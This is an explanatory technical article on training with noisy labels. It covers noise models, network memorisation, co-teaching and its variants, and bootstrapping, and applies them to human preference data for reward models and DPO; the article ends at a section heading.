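# Learning from noisy labels and its use on human preference data

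## What are noisy labels, and what are preference labels?

Learning from noisy labels is the part of machine learning that deals with training data in which some of the labels are wrong. In supervised learning, a model goes through many labelled examples (a photograph with the word "dog", say) and adjusts its parameters until it can predict the label from the example. Good labels are expensive, so researchers often use cheaper ones. They pay crowdworkers on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, or label each image with the search term that found it, and both methods introduce mistakes. Most of the work on the problem has focused on image classification, including co-teaching, bootstrapping and DivideMix, which all try to keep a network from learning the mistakes. The same problem now arises with language models, because their developers train them on human judgements about which of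 two responses is better, and people often disagree.

Every example has a true label, which is the correct one for the task, and a recorded label, which appears in the dataset. A recorded label is noisy if it differs from the true label, and the noise rate, ε, is the share of recorded labels that are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, puts ε between 8.0% and 38.5% in real datasets. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) describes two image datasets at the ends of this range. ANIMAL-10N, with a noise rate of about 8%, contains photographs of ten animals in easily confused pairs, such as cat and lynx, which fifteen students labelled after an hour of training. Clothing1M, with a noise rate of about 38.5%, contains a million garment photographs from shopping websites, with labels taken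 from keywords in the surrounding text. Both noise rates are estimates, because measuring ε exactly would require the true labels.

### Three models of label noise

To study wrong labels under control, researchers usually take a clean dataset and spoil it according to a rule. The simplest rule is symmetric noise, under which every wrong class is equally likely. With c classes, a label stays correct with probability 1 − ε and turns into each of the other classes with probability ε/(c − 1). If there are ten classes and ε is 0.45, a dog keeps the label "dog" 55% of the time and gets each of the nine wrong labels 5% of the time. (Some authors draw the replacement from all the classes, the true one included. Randomising half the labels in a ten-class dataset then gives ε = 0.45, since a tenth of the random labels happen to be right.)

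People do not confuse dogs with fish as often as with cats, and class-dependent noise, also called asymmetric noise, allows for this. A transition matrix T describes it: the entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i carries the recorded label j. With invented numbers for three classes, it might look like this:

| True class | Recorded as dog | Recorded as cat | Recorded as fish |
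|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Cat | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Fish | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal holds the share of correct labels in each class. If the classes are equally large, ε here is 0.18. Using the matrix means assuming that the probability of each label depends only on the true class, not on the particular picture. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), who built a training method on the matrix in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call this an approximation. It is most accurate when the classes themselves are hard for a layman to tell apart, as with dog breeds.

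The same ε can be mild or severe depending on where the errors go. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao et al., 2018) compares symmetric noise with pair flipping, in which all the errors from one class land in a single other class. With five classes and symmetric noise at ε = 0.5, 50% of the examples in a class keep the correct label and 12.5% get each wrong one, a lead of 37.5 points for the correct label. Under pair flipping at ε = 0.45, 55% keep the correct label and 45% get the same wrong one, so the lead is only 10 points. If ε is above 0.5 under pair flipping, the wrong label outnumbers the correct one, and no method can learn the true classes without some further assumption.

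With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the individual example, not just its class. A sharp photograph of a spaniel might have a 1% chance of being mislabeled, and a photograph of a dog that appears only as a brown shape in long grass a 40% chance. The simulation in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) gives each image its own flip rate, and the rates average to the overall ε. This kind of noise is closer to human error, but it is hard to simulate. Li and Zhu point out that the usual methods base the noise on the errors of a partly trained network, which may differ from the errors people make. Instance-dependent noise also makes wrong labels harder to find, because they are concentrated among examples that would be difficult even with correct labels.

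### What networks do with wrong labels

A classifier outputs a probability for each class. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the recorded label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset, and the formula treats correct and wrong labels the same way, so a network with enough capacity can lower the loss on both.

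Ordinary neural networks can memorise large training sets even when the labels are random. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) trained existing networks on two standard image datasets after replacing every label with a random one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a version of Google's Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about chance, compared with about 86% when it was trained on the true labels with the same settings. On ImageNet, with more than a million images in 1,000 classes, the network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Fitting random labels required no retuning and lengthened training by only a small constant factor. Regularisation (techniques such as weight decay and dropout that discourage overfitting) did not reliably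 prevent it, and the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with these techniques switched on. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the random share.

Fitting individual wrong labels in this way is called memorisation. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues studied when it happens during training in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tracked the networks after each epoch, or pass through the training data. Accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. They explain this by suggesting that training picks up shared patterns first. Thousands of correctly labelled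 sevens change the parameters in much the same direction, whereas the change from a seven labelled "2" gets little reinforcement from other examples. In a second experiment, they trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the networks classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others wrongly nearly every time, so some examples are easier than others. With random data, this difference mostly disappeared. They also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed memorisation considerably with little harm to learning on real data.

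These two results are the field's starting point, and nearly a decade later they still hold, with qualifications. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, still say that training often follows this sequence, from shared pattern to memorised error, when some of the labels are wrong. They trained a plain fully connected network on MNIST and measured how much its predictions revealed about the recorded labels beyond what the true digit revealed. On the training images, this measure rose as the network fitted more of the wrong labels. It stayed near zero on new images with wrong labels drawn afresh by the same rule, so the network had learned the individual errors and not a pattern in them. Small language models can go through the whole sequence. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained transformers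 from scratch on four-digit addition with 5% of the sums wrong. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct answer on nearly all the wrongly labelled sums, though it had never seen those sums with their correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers from the training data.

However, Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the reverse order on modular arithmetic and MNIST, where their networks fitted the noisy labels slightly before the clean ones. The gap was modest, and they trained with the full dataset in every update, whereas most practical training uses small random batches, so the result limits the earlier finding more than it overturns it. Still, anyone who relies on the order should check that it holds in their own setting.

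The damage from fitting noisy labels can also depend on the network's size and depth. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, but a fifth of the training pictures were cars labelled "cat" or "dog" by coin toss. As small or shallow networks fitted the cars, they got worse at cats and dogs. Large, deep networks hardly did, and their best test accuracy came after they had fitted every random label. This weakens the case for stopping training early, but it does not show that the noise is harmless, because the comparison is between earlier and later points of the same run, not with a run on clean labels. Song and colleagues compare noisy with clean labels for CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.4, and a wide gap remains even with regularisation. Why a network can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still predict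 well is an open question, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still begins its discussion of it with the random-label experiment. Co-teaching does not depend on the answer, because it uses only the early phase of training, when a small loss suggests a correct label.

### Preference labels and how models learn from them

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt was judged better. A developer gets both responses from a language model and asks an annotator to choose between them. Sometimes a stronger language model chooses instead. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair.

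*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages in which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs. The first stage produces a reward model, typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single score for a response to a prompt. In the second stage, the language model being trained writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the expected score. A penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the language model from producing only a few high-scoring answers. The human labels affect the second stage only through the reward model, so any errors the reward model has learned become part of the second stage's training target.

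To learn scores from comparisons, the reward model needs an assumption that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. Let the reward margin m be the score of the response labelled as preferred minus the score of the other. The probability of that preference is then

σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of −2 gives 0.12. The loss for the pair is

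−log σ(m),

which is just cross-entropy with two classes. It comes to 0.13 at m = 2, 0.69 at m = 0 and 2.13 at m = −2. Only the difference between the scores matters, and adding 10 to both would change nothing. The strength with which a pair pushes its margin upwards is 1 − σ(m), so a pair at m = −2 pushes about seven times as hard as one at m = 2. The pairs whose labels contradict the reward model therefore move it most, and once the reward model is any good, wrong labels will be among them.

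Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. The loss is again −log σ(m), with a log-probability ratio in place of the score:

m = β [log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(other) / π_ref(other))].

π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, π_ref is the probability under the frozen starting model, and β is a constant that scales the margin. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the bracket is log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the margin is then 0.14 and the loss is 0.63, only slightly below its starting value of 0.69.

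### What is special about a preference label

A preference label can be wrong in only one way, by naming the worse response as the better one, while an image label can be wrong in many. This error is called a flip because it swaps the two responses. In the loss, a flip turns m into −m, and the loss on the swapped pair exceeds the loss on the original by exactly m. Finding a flip also gives the correct label, but someone who discovers that "fish" is wrong for a picture still has to find the right one. All this assumes that one response is in fact better. It is less obvious that a correct label exists for a pair of responses than for a picture of a dog or a fish, given that annotators agree with one another only 60–70% of the time in figures that Zhang, Jing and colleagues cite from Anthropic and NVIDIA.

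With two classes, the noise models also simplify. Symmetric noise and pair flipping are the same, because there is only one wrong label. Class-dependent noise arises only if annotators favour a position, because the classes are "the first response is better" and "the second is better", and the order of the responses is arbitrary. Instance-dependent noise remains and is likely, since annotators make more errors on close calls than when choosing between a good answer and a useless one. Experiments mostly use symmetric noise, however, swapping the responses in, for example, 20% or 40% of the pairs at random. These swaps add to any flips already in the data and undo a few of them. If 20% of the labels were already wrong, swapping 40% at random gives ε = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44.

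That figure is close to 0.5, the noise rate at which a preference label becomes useless. If response A is truly better than B, the label names A with probability 1 − ε. If B is truly better, the label names A with probability ε. At ε = 0.5 the two probabilities are equal, so the label gives no information about which response is better. Over many similar pairs with noise rate ε, the average loss is lowest where σ(m) = 1 − ε, which means a margin of 1.39 at ε = 0.2, 0.41 at ε = 0.4 and zero at ε = 0.5. The information in a label falls faster than the noise rate suggests. If either response is equally likely to be the better one, a correct label carries one bit, and a label with noise rate ε carries 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits. That is 0.53 at ε = 0.1, 0.28 at 0.2 and only 0.03 at 0.4. A ten-class image label under symmetric noise tolerates much more noise, and becomes useless only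 at ε = 0.9.

When the flip rate ε exceeds 0.5, the labels become informative again, but in reverse. Baygorrea and Gomes gave every MNIST digit a wrong label, and test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned which digit each image was not. Preference pairs have only two possible labels, so the reversal is complete, and training on a dataset with every label flipped would produce a good reward model with its sign reversed. Nobody can tell from the labels alone whether ε is 0.3 or 0.7, so in practice researchers assume that annotators are right more often than they are wrong.

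## How does co-teaching find correct labels by their small loss?

Co-teaching trains two networks side by side. In every batch, each network selects the examples with the smallest loss, whose labels are assumed to be mostly correct, and the other network trains on them. This kind of filtering, called small-loss selection, depends on the networks having learned the common patterns but not yet memorised the wrong labels.

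### Why a small loss suggests a correct label

Suppose two photographs of dogs are in the training set, one labelled "dog" and the other "cat". A few epochs into training, the network has learned roughly what dogs look like but has memorised neither picture. It might give both pictures a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.15 for "cat". The loss is 0.36 on the correct label and 1.90 on the wrong one, so sorting by loss puts the correct label first. If training continues on both pictures, the network may eventually memorise the wrong label and give "cat" a probability of 0.98 for that picture. Both losses are then close to zero, and the ranking no longer indicates which label is correct. Selection therefore has to begin early and keep the wrong labels out of training from then on.

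The gap between the losses depends on the transition matrix. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) showed in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* that when the noise depends only on the true class, the network with the lowest average loss on unlimited noisy data outputs the matrix row for each example's true class. With the invented matrix for dogs, cats and fish above, it would give every dog 0.70 for "dog", 0.28 for "cat" and 0.02 for "fish". Among the pictures labelled "cat", the real cats would have a loss of −log 0.78 = 0.25 and the dogs a loss of −log 0.28 = 1.27. Correct labels have the smaller loss whenever each diagonal entry is the largest in its row and its column.

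A real network only approximates this ideal. Gui and colleagues proved that the losses keep their order if the network's probabilities are off by less than half the gap between the two entries, which is 0.25 for the cats and dogs. This helps explain why pair flipping is much harder than symmetric noise. With ten classes and symmetric noise at ε = 0.5, the entries are 0.5 and 0.056, so the network can be off by 0.22. Under pair flipping at ε = 0.45, they are 0.55 and 0.45, so it can be off by only 0.05. When Gui and colleagues raised pair flipping on CIFAR-10 to 50% and 60%, which breaks the condition on the matrix, wrong labels could have smaller losses than correct ones.

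Their result covers only examples with the same recorded label. Suppose annotators label one class correctly 40% of the time and spread the rest of its labels across many classes. A correct label in that class has a loss of 0.92 even for the ideal network. If 45% of the examples in another class carry the same wrong label, their loss would be 0.80. Ranking the whole batch by loss would then put those wrong labels ahead of the correct labels in the first class.

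*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Andi Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that loss separates correct labels from wrong ones at a certain point in training, in a simplified setting with two classes and a two-layer network. Each example has a signal that it shares with its class and a random pattern of its own. The network learns the signal faster, so at the end of an early stage it assigns every training example to its true class, whatever the recorded label. The logistic loss, which has the same formula as the preference loss, is log 2 (0.69) when the network is undecided. At the end of the early stage, therefore, every correct label has a loss of at most 0.69 and every wrong label has a loss of at least 0.69. Later the network uses the individual patterns to fit wrong labels, and its test error rises.

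The same order appeared in a deeper network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the wrong labels fell at first and then climbed to 100%. Still, the perfect separation in the proof depends heavily on its assumptions. The signal is equally clear in every example and the labels are flipped at random, so the proof leaves out ambiguous images, such as a blurred dog in long grass. In practice, no one can compute when the early stage ends, and the paper suggests watching validation accuracy instead.

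### The algorithm

Han and colleagues start with two networks, f and g, that have the same architecture but different random starting parameters. For each mini-batch, training goes as follows:

1. Both networks compute their loss on every example in the batch.
2. Network f selects a share R(T) of the batch, namely the examples on which its own loss is smallest. Network g does the same with its own losses.
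3. Network f updates its parameters on the examples that g selected, and g updates on the examples that f selected.

Neither network trains on an example that both reject, but the example stays in the dataset and gets another chance in the next epoch. The share kept is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/T_k, 1),

where T is the number of the epoch (not the transition matrix), τ is the share the networks eventually drop, and T_k is the epoch at which they reach it. Han and colleagues set τ to the noise rate ε and T_k to 10. With a batch of 128 and τ = 0.45, each network keeps about 122 examples at epoch 1, about 99 at epoch 5, and about 70 from epoch 10 onwards. They keep nearly everything at first because a network hardly memorises in the earliest epochs, and drop more as the danger grows.

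The final figure of 70 is also the average number of correct labels in such a batch, but the number varies between batches. A batch with 64 wrong labels is not unusual at ε = 0.45, and at least 6 of the 70 labels that each network keeps from it must be wrong, even if the ranking is perfect. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) attributes the weak results of batch-by-batch selection on real data to the hidden assumption that every batch has the same noise rate. Ranking the whole dataset before each epoch avoids the problem, but every example then has to pass through the network at least twice per epoch. As a compromise, the paper proposes setting one threshold for the whole epoch and applying it within each batch.

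### Why exchange the selections?

The algorithm could also run with one network that selects its own examples, but this risks confirmation bias. If the network gives a wrongly labelled picture a small loss, it trains on that picture, which lowers the loss further and makes the network even more likely to select the picture next time.

Han and colleagues make this criticism of MentorNet, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2018. MentorNet uses an extra network to choose examples for the main one. Without clean validation data, it has to rely on a fixed rule, such as choosing examples with small losses. The co-teaching experiments use this "self-paced" version, which is in effect small-loss selection with a single network.

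*Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2017) had already used two networks, but it ignores the loss and updates both networks only on the examples where their predictions differ. Han and colleagues found that the share of correct labels among those examples was no higher than in the whole dataset. A more basic weakness is that updates stop once the networks agree, even if they agree on a wrong answer. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that the rule converges quickly for simple linear classifiers, but they also constructed a case in which the error very probably stays at 1/8 or more however long training runs.

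Co-teaching combines MentorNet's small-loss selection with Decoupling's two networks. Han and colleagues argue that networks with different starting parameters make different mistakes, and compare the exchange to students checking each other's exam papers. The exchange does not reduce the number of wrong labels in a batch. If each network's 70 examples include 10 wrong ones, each still trains on 10 after the swap. Any benefit must come over time, since f trains on its own mistaken choice only if g selects it too. But g has just trained on that choice, which makes g somewhat more likely to select it, so the exchange can slow the feedback loop but not stop it.

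### The results of 2018

Han and colleagues tested co-teaching with nine-layer convolutional networks trained for 200 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They added the label noise themselves, repeated each experiment five times and averaged test accuracy over the last ten epochs. "Loss correction" in the table is the method of Patrini and colleagues, which estimates the transition matrix from a first network and uses that matrix to adjust the loss.

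| Data and noise | Standard | Loss correction | Decoupling | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair 45% | 56.52 | 0.24 | 58.03 | 80.88 | **87.63** |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 66.05 | 79.61 | 81.15 | 90.05 | **91.32** |
| MNIST, symmetric 20% | 94.05 | **98.80** | 95.70 | 96.70 | 97.25 |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.50 | 6.61 | 48.80 | 58.14 | **72.62** |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.87 | 59.83 | 51.49 | 71.10 | **74.02** |
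| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.25 | **84.55** | 80.44 | 80.76 | 82.32 |
| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 31.99 | 1.60 | 26.05 | 31.60 | **34.81** |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.21 | 41.04 | 25.80 | 39.00 | **41.37** |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.55 | **61.87** | 44.52 | 52.13 | 54.23 |

Co-teaching did best in all six cases with heavy noise. At 20% symmetric noise, loss correction did best on every dataset, by more than seven points on CIFAR-100. The matrix is easy to estimate when symmetric noise is mild, and loss correction can use all the examples, while co-teaching discards some of the correct ones. The estimate fails badly under pair flipping, where loss correction's accuracy of 0.24% on MNIST suggests that the network had learned to predict the wrong class of each pair.

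Compared with MentorNet, the second network added between 0.5 and 3.2 points in seven of the nine cases. In the other two, pair flipping on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it added about 7 and 14 points. With symmetric noise, most of the improvement over standard training therefore came from the small-loss rule, which one network can apply alone.

Averaging over the last ten epochs also favours any method that prevents a late decline in accuracy. Gui and colleagues reran co-teaching and standard training and reported accuracy both at the epoch with the best validation score and at the end. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels randomised (ε = 0.45), standard training finished at 55.24%, but at its best validation epoch it had reached 84.85%, almost the same as co-teaching's 85.14%. With 40% pair flips, standard training at its best epoch beat co-teaching by 83.20% to 78.18%. Co-teaching kept its advantage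 in some of the CIFAR-100 tests, such as 63.65% against 53.00% with 40% of the labels randomised. If a usable validation set is available, early stopping is therefore worth trying before training two networks.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment with half the labels randomised, 92.25% of the labels co-teaching selected were correct, compared with 55% of all labels. With 40% pair flips, the figure was 81.36% on CIFAR-10 but only 65.21% on CIFAR-100, where picking at random would have given 60%.

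All these results are dated, because the networks were small and newer methods do more than discard examples. In their 2024 survey, Li and Zhu rate semi-supervised methods such as DivideMix higher because these also learn from images whose labels they flag as probably wrong.

### The need to know the noise rate

Co-teaching needs a value for τ, and in these experiments Han and colleagues knew ε because they had added the noise themselves. They also tried other values of τ on MNIST:

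| Noise | τ = 0.5ε | τ = 0.75ε | τ = ε | τ = 1.25ε | τ = 1.5ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 45% | 66.74 | 77.86 | 87.63 | 97.89 | 69.47 |
| Symmetric 50% | 75.89 | 82.00 | 91.32 | 98.62 | 79.43 |
| Symmetric 20% | 94.94 | 96.25 | 97.25 | 98.90 | 99.39 |

Setting τ to half the true noise rate ε lowered accuracy by about 21 points under pair flipping, because with τ = 0.225 each network kept 99 of 128 examples, of which only about 70 could be correct. The true noise rate was never the best setting. Raising τ to 1.25ε increased accuracy by about ten points under pair flipping, presumably because the examples near the cut-off are the most likely to be wrong. At 1.5ε, accuracy collapsed in both cases with heavy noise, and Han and colleagues suggest that too little training data remained. How fast R(T) falls mattered much less, except in one of the settings they tried.

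On real data, nobody knows ε exactly. Han and colleagues suggest inferring it from a validation set. Yu, Han and colleagues (*How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, 2019) note that such estimates tend to be inaccurate, and on their more realistic datasets they continue after epoch 10 to lower the share of examples kept. With τ = 0.3, the share falls from 70% at epoch 10 to 40% at the last epoch. This guards against an estimate that is too low, but it discards more correct labels if the estimate was right.

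### Should the two networks differ or agree?

Exchanging examples is supposed to help because the two networks make different mistakes. At first, these differences come mainly from the networks' random starting parameters, and nothing in co-teaching maintains them. Both networks see the same batches and train on overlapping selections. Yu and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on MNIST ten times and measured the distance between their predictions. The distance shrank steadily under co-teaching but stayed large under Decoupling. Once two networks rank a batch in the same order, they select the same examples, so the exchange changes nothing and co-teaching becomes equivalent to self-paced MentorNet with twice the computation.

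Their remedy, Co-teaching+, adds Decoupling's rule as a filter. The networks set aside every example on which they predict the same class. Each network then selects its small-loss examples from the rest and passes them to the other. In their experiments, Co-teaching+ beat co-teaching on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its accuracy was higher than co-teaching's under 50% symmetric noise (41.19% against 37.09%) but lower under 45% pair flips (26.54% against 27.41%). It also usually needs a warm-up of ordinary co-teaching, which lasted 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 100 on Tiny-ImageNet.

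Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, took the opposite approach and pushed the networks together. Their method, JoCoR, gives each example one joint loss,

(1 − λ)(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) + λD,

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two networks' cross-entropy losses, D measures the difference between their predicted probabilities, and λ sets its weight. Both networks then train on the examples with the smallest joint loss, so there is no exchange. The reasoning is that two different models will often agree on a correct label but rarely on the same wrong one. Suppose a picture has the label "dog" and both networks confidently predict "dog". Co-teaching+ drops the picture because the networks agree, and JoCoR keeps it for the same reason. If one network predicts "cat", the picture becomes a candidate for Co-teaching+, while JoCoR's joint loss rises and makes selection less likely.

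Two groups reran all three methods and got different rankings. Wei and colleagues report accuracy averaged over the last ten epochs, while Gui and colleagues report it for the final epoch.

| Experiment | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 78.23 | 78.71 | **85.73** |
| Wei and colleagues, CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 71.30 | 57.05 | **79.41** |
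| Wei and colleagues, CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 34.96 | 40.04 | **43.49** |
| Gui and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 50% randomised | 85.09 | **86.48** | 85.86 |
| Gui and colleagues, CIFAR-10, pair 40% | 71.76 | 81.47 | **83.42** |
| Gui and colleagues, CIFAR-100, 40% randomised | 63.23 | 62.69 | **66.10** |

JoCoR leads in most rows, though Wei and colleagues chose λ with a clean validation set, which many users would not have. Co-teaching+ was inconsistent across experiments. At about the same noise level on CIFAR-10, it scored 14 points below co-teaching in one group's tests and slightly above it in the other's. This may be partly because its filter leaves few examples to train on. Wei and colleagues point to this shortage on MNIST with 80% symmetric noise, where co-teaching+ reached 58.92% and co-teaching reached 79.73%.

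An ablation by Wei and colleagues tests the argument for the exchange more directly. They set λ, the weight on JoCoR's agreement term, to zero, which leaves two networks that train on the same examples, selected by the sum of their losses, with no pressure to agree. At 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, this version was about as accurate as co-teaching, and its selections contained more correct labels. Both still declined after their peak, while full JoCoR declined much less. On MNIST, JoCoR's accuracy improved as λ rose from 0.05 to 0.95. A second network therefore seems to help, but combining the two losses works about as well as exchanging selections, and there is little evidence that the networks need to stay different. The agreement term probably also helps because a network that must match its partner's predictions is less free to memorise labels independently.

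### Hard examples and rare classes

Small-loss selection is still widely used, and work from 2025 and 2026 focuses on the correct labels it discards. A network can have a high loss on a correctly labelled picture that is blurred or unusual. Raising the loss threshold keeps more of these pictures but also admits more wrong labels. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) addresses this trade-off by re-examining the rejected examples and tracking how the model's predictions on them change during training. In the reported experiments, this recovered correct labels without increasing the share of wrong labels in the selection.

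Rare classes are a more serious problem, because a network that has seen few examples of a class gives that class low probabilities, so its losses are high even on correctly labeled examples. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* tested co-teaching on skin images with 20% instance-dependent label noise. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labeled examples of the most common class, but in two of the rarer classes, most of the correctly labeled examples had higher losses than most of the wrongly labeled examples in the dataset.

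*Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) found that co-teaching can fail on rare classes. Li and Wang trained a small classifier on the output of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network whose parameters they kept frozen. Their main dataset had eight kinds of skin lesion, the most common 54 times as frequent as the rarest. With 40% symmetric noise, co-teaching had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in each class) of 50.5%, compared with 45.4% for plain training. When the 40% of wrong labels instead went to similar-looking diagnoses, co-teaching fell to 35.1%, while plain training scored 53.6%. Co-teaching did not recognise a single test image from three of the rare classes, but its ordinary accuracy was still 68.1%, so the failure would not have been visible from that figure alone. Co-teaching did not fail this way on a dataset of blood cells with more even classes.

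Their conclusion that small-loss selection "fundamentally fails" with frozen features is stronger than their measurements support. They base it on a 53–61% overlap between the loss distributions of correct and wrong labels. Despite such an overlap, the examples with the lowest losses can still be mostly correctly labeled, and small-loss selection keeps those examples. They compared small-loss selection with keeping examples whose recorded label matches the classifier's prediction, and selected the same number by each rule. Under 40% symmetric noise, 95.2% of the labels selected by small loss were correct, compared with 82.2% for the alternative. With confusions between similar diagnoses, the figures were 82.2% and 79.2%. When they kept about 60% of the examples with this second kind of noise, only 68.4% of the labels selected by small loss were correct.

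A better explanation for the collapse is that co-teaching compares losses across classes. Both networks train on few examples of a rare diagnosis, so both give those examples high losses and drop them, which leaves even fewer to train on. Exchanging selections cannot correct a mistake that both networks make. Gui and colleagues had already recommended ranking each recorded class separately and averaging each example's loss over the epochs to smooth out random fluctuations. On CIFAR-10 with confusions between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, this raised the share of correct labels in the selection from 90.58% to 94.96% at their highest noise setting. Each rare class would then have its own quota, but setting the quotas requires a noise rate for every class, which is harder to estimate than a single ε.

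## How does bootstrapping let a model overrule its labels?

Bootstrapping trains the network towards a mixture of the recorded label and the network's own current prediction. It keeps every example, whereas co-teaching drops those whose labels look wrong. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, argued that a wrong label will usually conflict with what the network has learned from similar examples, so the target should give some weight to the network's prediction. Better targets should in turn produce better predictions.

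The name "bootstrapping" refers to pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps. Reed and colleagues took it from David Yarowsky's 1995 work on telling apart the meanings of a word. Yarowsky's algorithm learned from a few labelled sentences, used what it had learned to label more, and repeated the cycle on the larger set. The method is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, which resamples a dataset to estimate uncertainty.

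### The hard and soft losses

Let p be the network's predicted probabilities and y the recorded label, written as a 1 for the recorded class and a 0 for every other class. Let z be the network's top prediction, written the same way. The hard loss is

−Σₖ [β yₖ + (1 − β) zₖ] log pₖ,

and the soft loss uses the probabilities themselves in place of the top prediction:

−Σₖ [β yₖ + (1 − β) pₖ] log pₖ.

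(The 2014 paper omits the minus sign from both formulas.) The constant β, unrelated to the β in DPO, is the recorded label's share of the target. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary training, and at β = 0 the network trains only on its own predictions.

Suppose the classes are 0 and 1, the recorded label is 1, and the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.2. Cross-entropy pulls the logit (the score that the logistic function turns into a probability) upward with a strength equal to the target minus the probability, which is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The network's top prediction is class 0, so hard bootstrapping with β = 0.8 lowers the target for class 1 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which reduces the pull to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

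The soft loss equals β times the ordinary cross-entropy plus (1 − β) times the entropy of the prediction, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ. Entropy measures how uncertain the prediction is. With two classes, it is 0.69 for an even split, 0.50 for 0.2 against 0.8, and zero for certainty. Minimising it makes the network more confident in whichever class already has the highest probability. This only works if the gradient also passes through the prediction inside the target. If the code treats the target as a constant, the entropy term contributes no gradient, and soft bootstrapping is ordinary training with every gradient multiplied by β.

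Label smoothing also softens the target, but it does so on every example, regardless of the prediction. It takes a fixed share of the probability from the recorded class and spreads it evenly over all classes. With a share of 0.2, the target in the example is 0.9 and the pull is 0.7. The two methods differ more when the network agrees with the label, because hard bootstrapping softens the target only when the network contradicts the label. At a predicted probability of 0.95, hard bootstrapping has a target of 1 and still pulls the prediction up, while label smoothing has a target of 0.9 and pulls it down, which limits the network's confidence.

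### Tests on digits, faces and objects

Reed and colleagues corrupted MNIST labels with a fixed random permutation of the digits, so that every corrupted 3, for example, might become an 8. They trained a network in the ordinary way and then continued with bootstrapping. The best β was 0.8 for the hard loss and 0.95 for the soft one. They plotted the accuracies but did not tabulate them. Hard bootstrapping clearly beat ordinary training and came close to another of their methods, which learns the transition matrix. Soft bootstrapping was only slightly better than ordinary training overall.

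The second test used 4,178 photographs of faces, each labelled with one of seven emotions, a task on which people may disagree. Accuracy was 85.3% with ordinary training, 85.6% with soft bootstrapping and 86.8% with hard bootstrapping. Accuracy here is agreement with the recorded test labels, so the improvement cannot show whether the labels that the network discounted were mistakes or reasonable minority readings of an ambiguous face.

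In object detection, the main labelling error was that annotators had not drawn a box around every person, so the ordinary loss penalised a network for finding someone they had missed. Hard bootstrapping raised average precision, a summary of detection accuracy, from 30.9% to 44.6%, and soft bootstrapping raised it to 43.6%. However, an existing heuristic that left the four most confident detections out of the loss reached 44.1%, so most of the gain came from no longer penalising confident detections. On a task with 200 kinds of object, hard bootstrapping raised the average only from 39.8% to 40.3%.

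### Why a fixed weight is not enough

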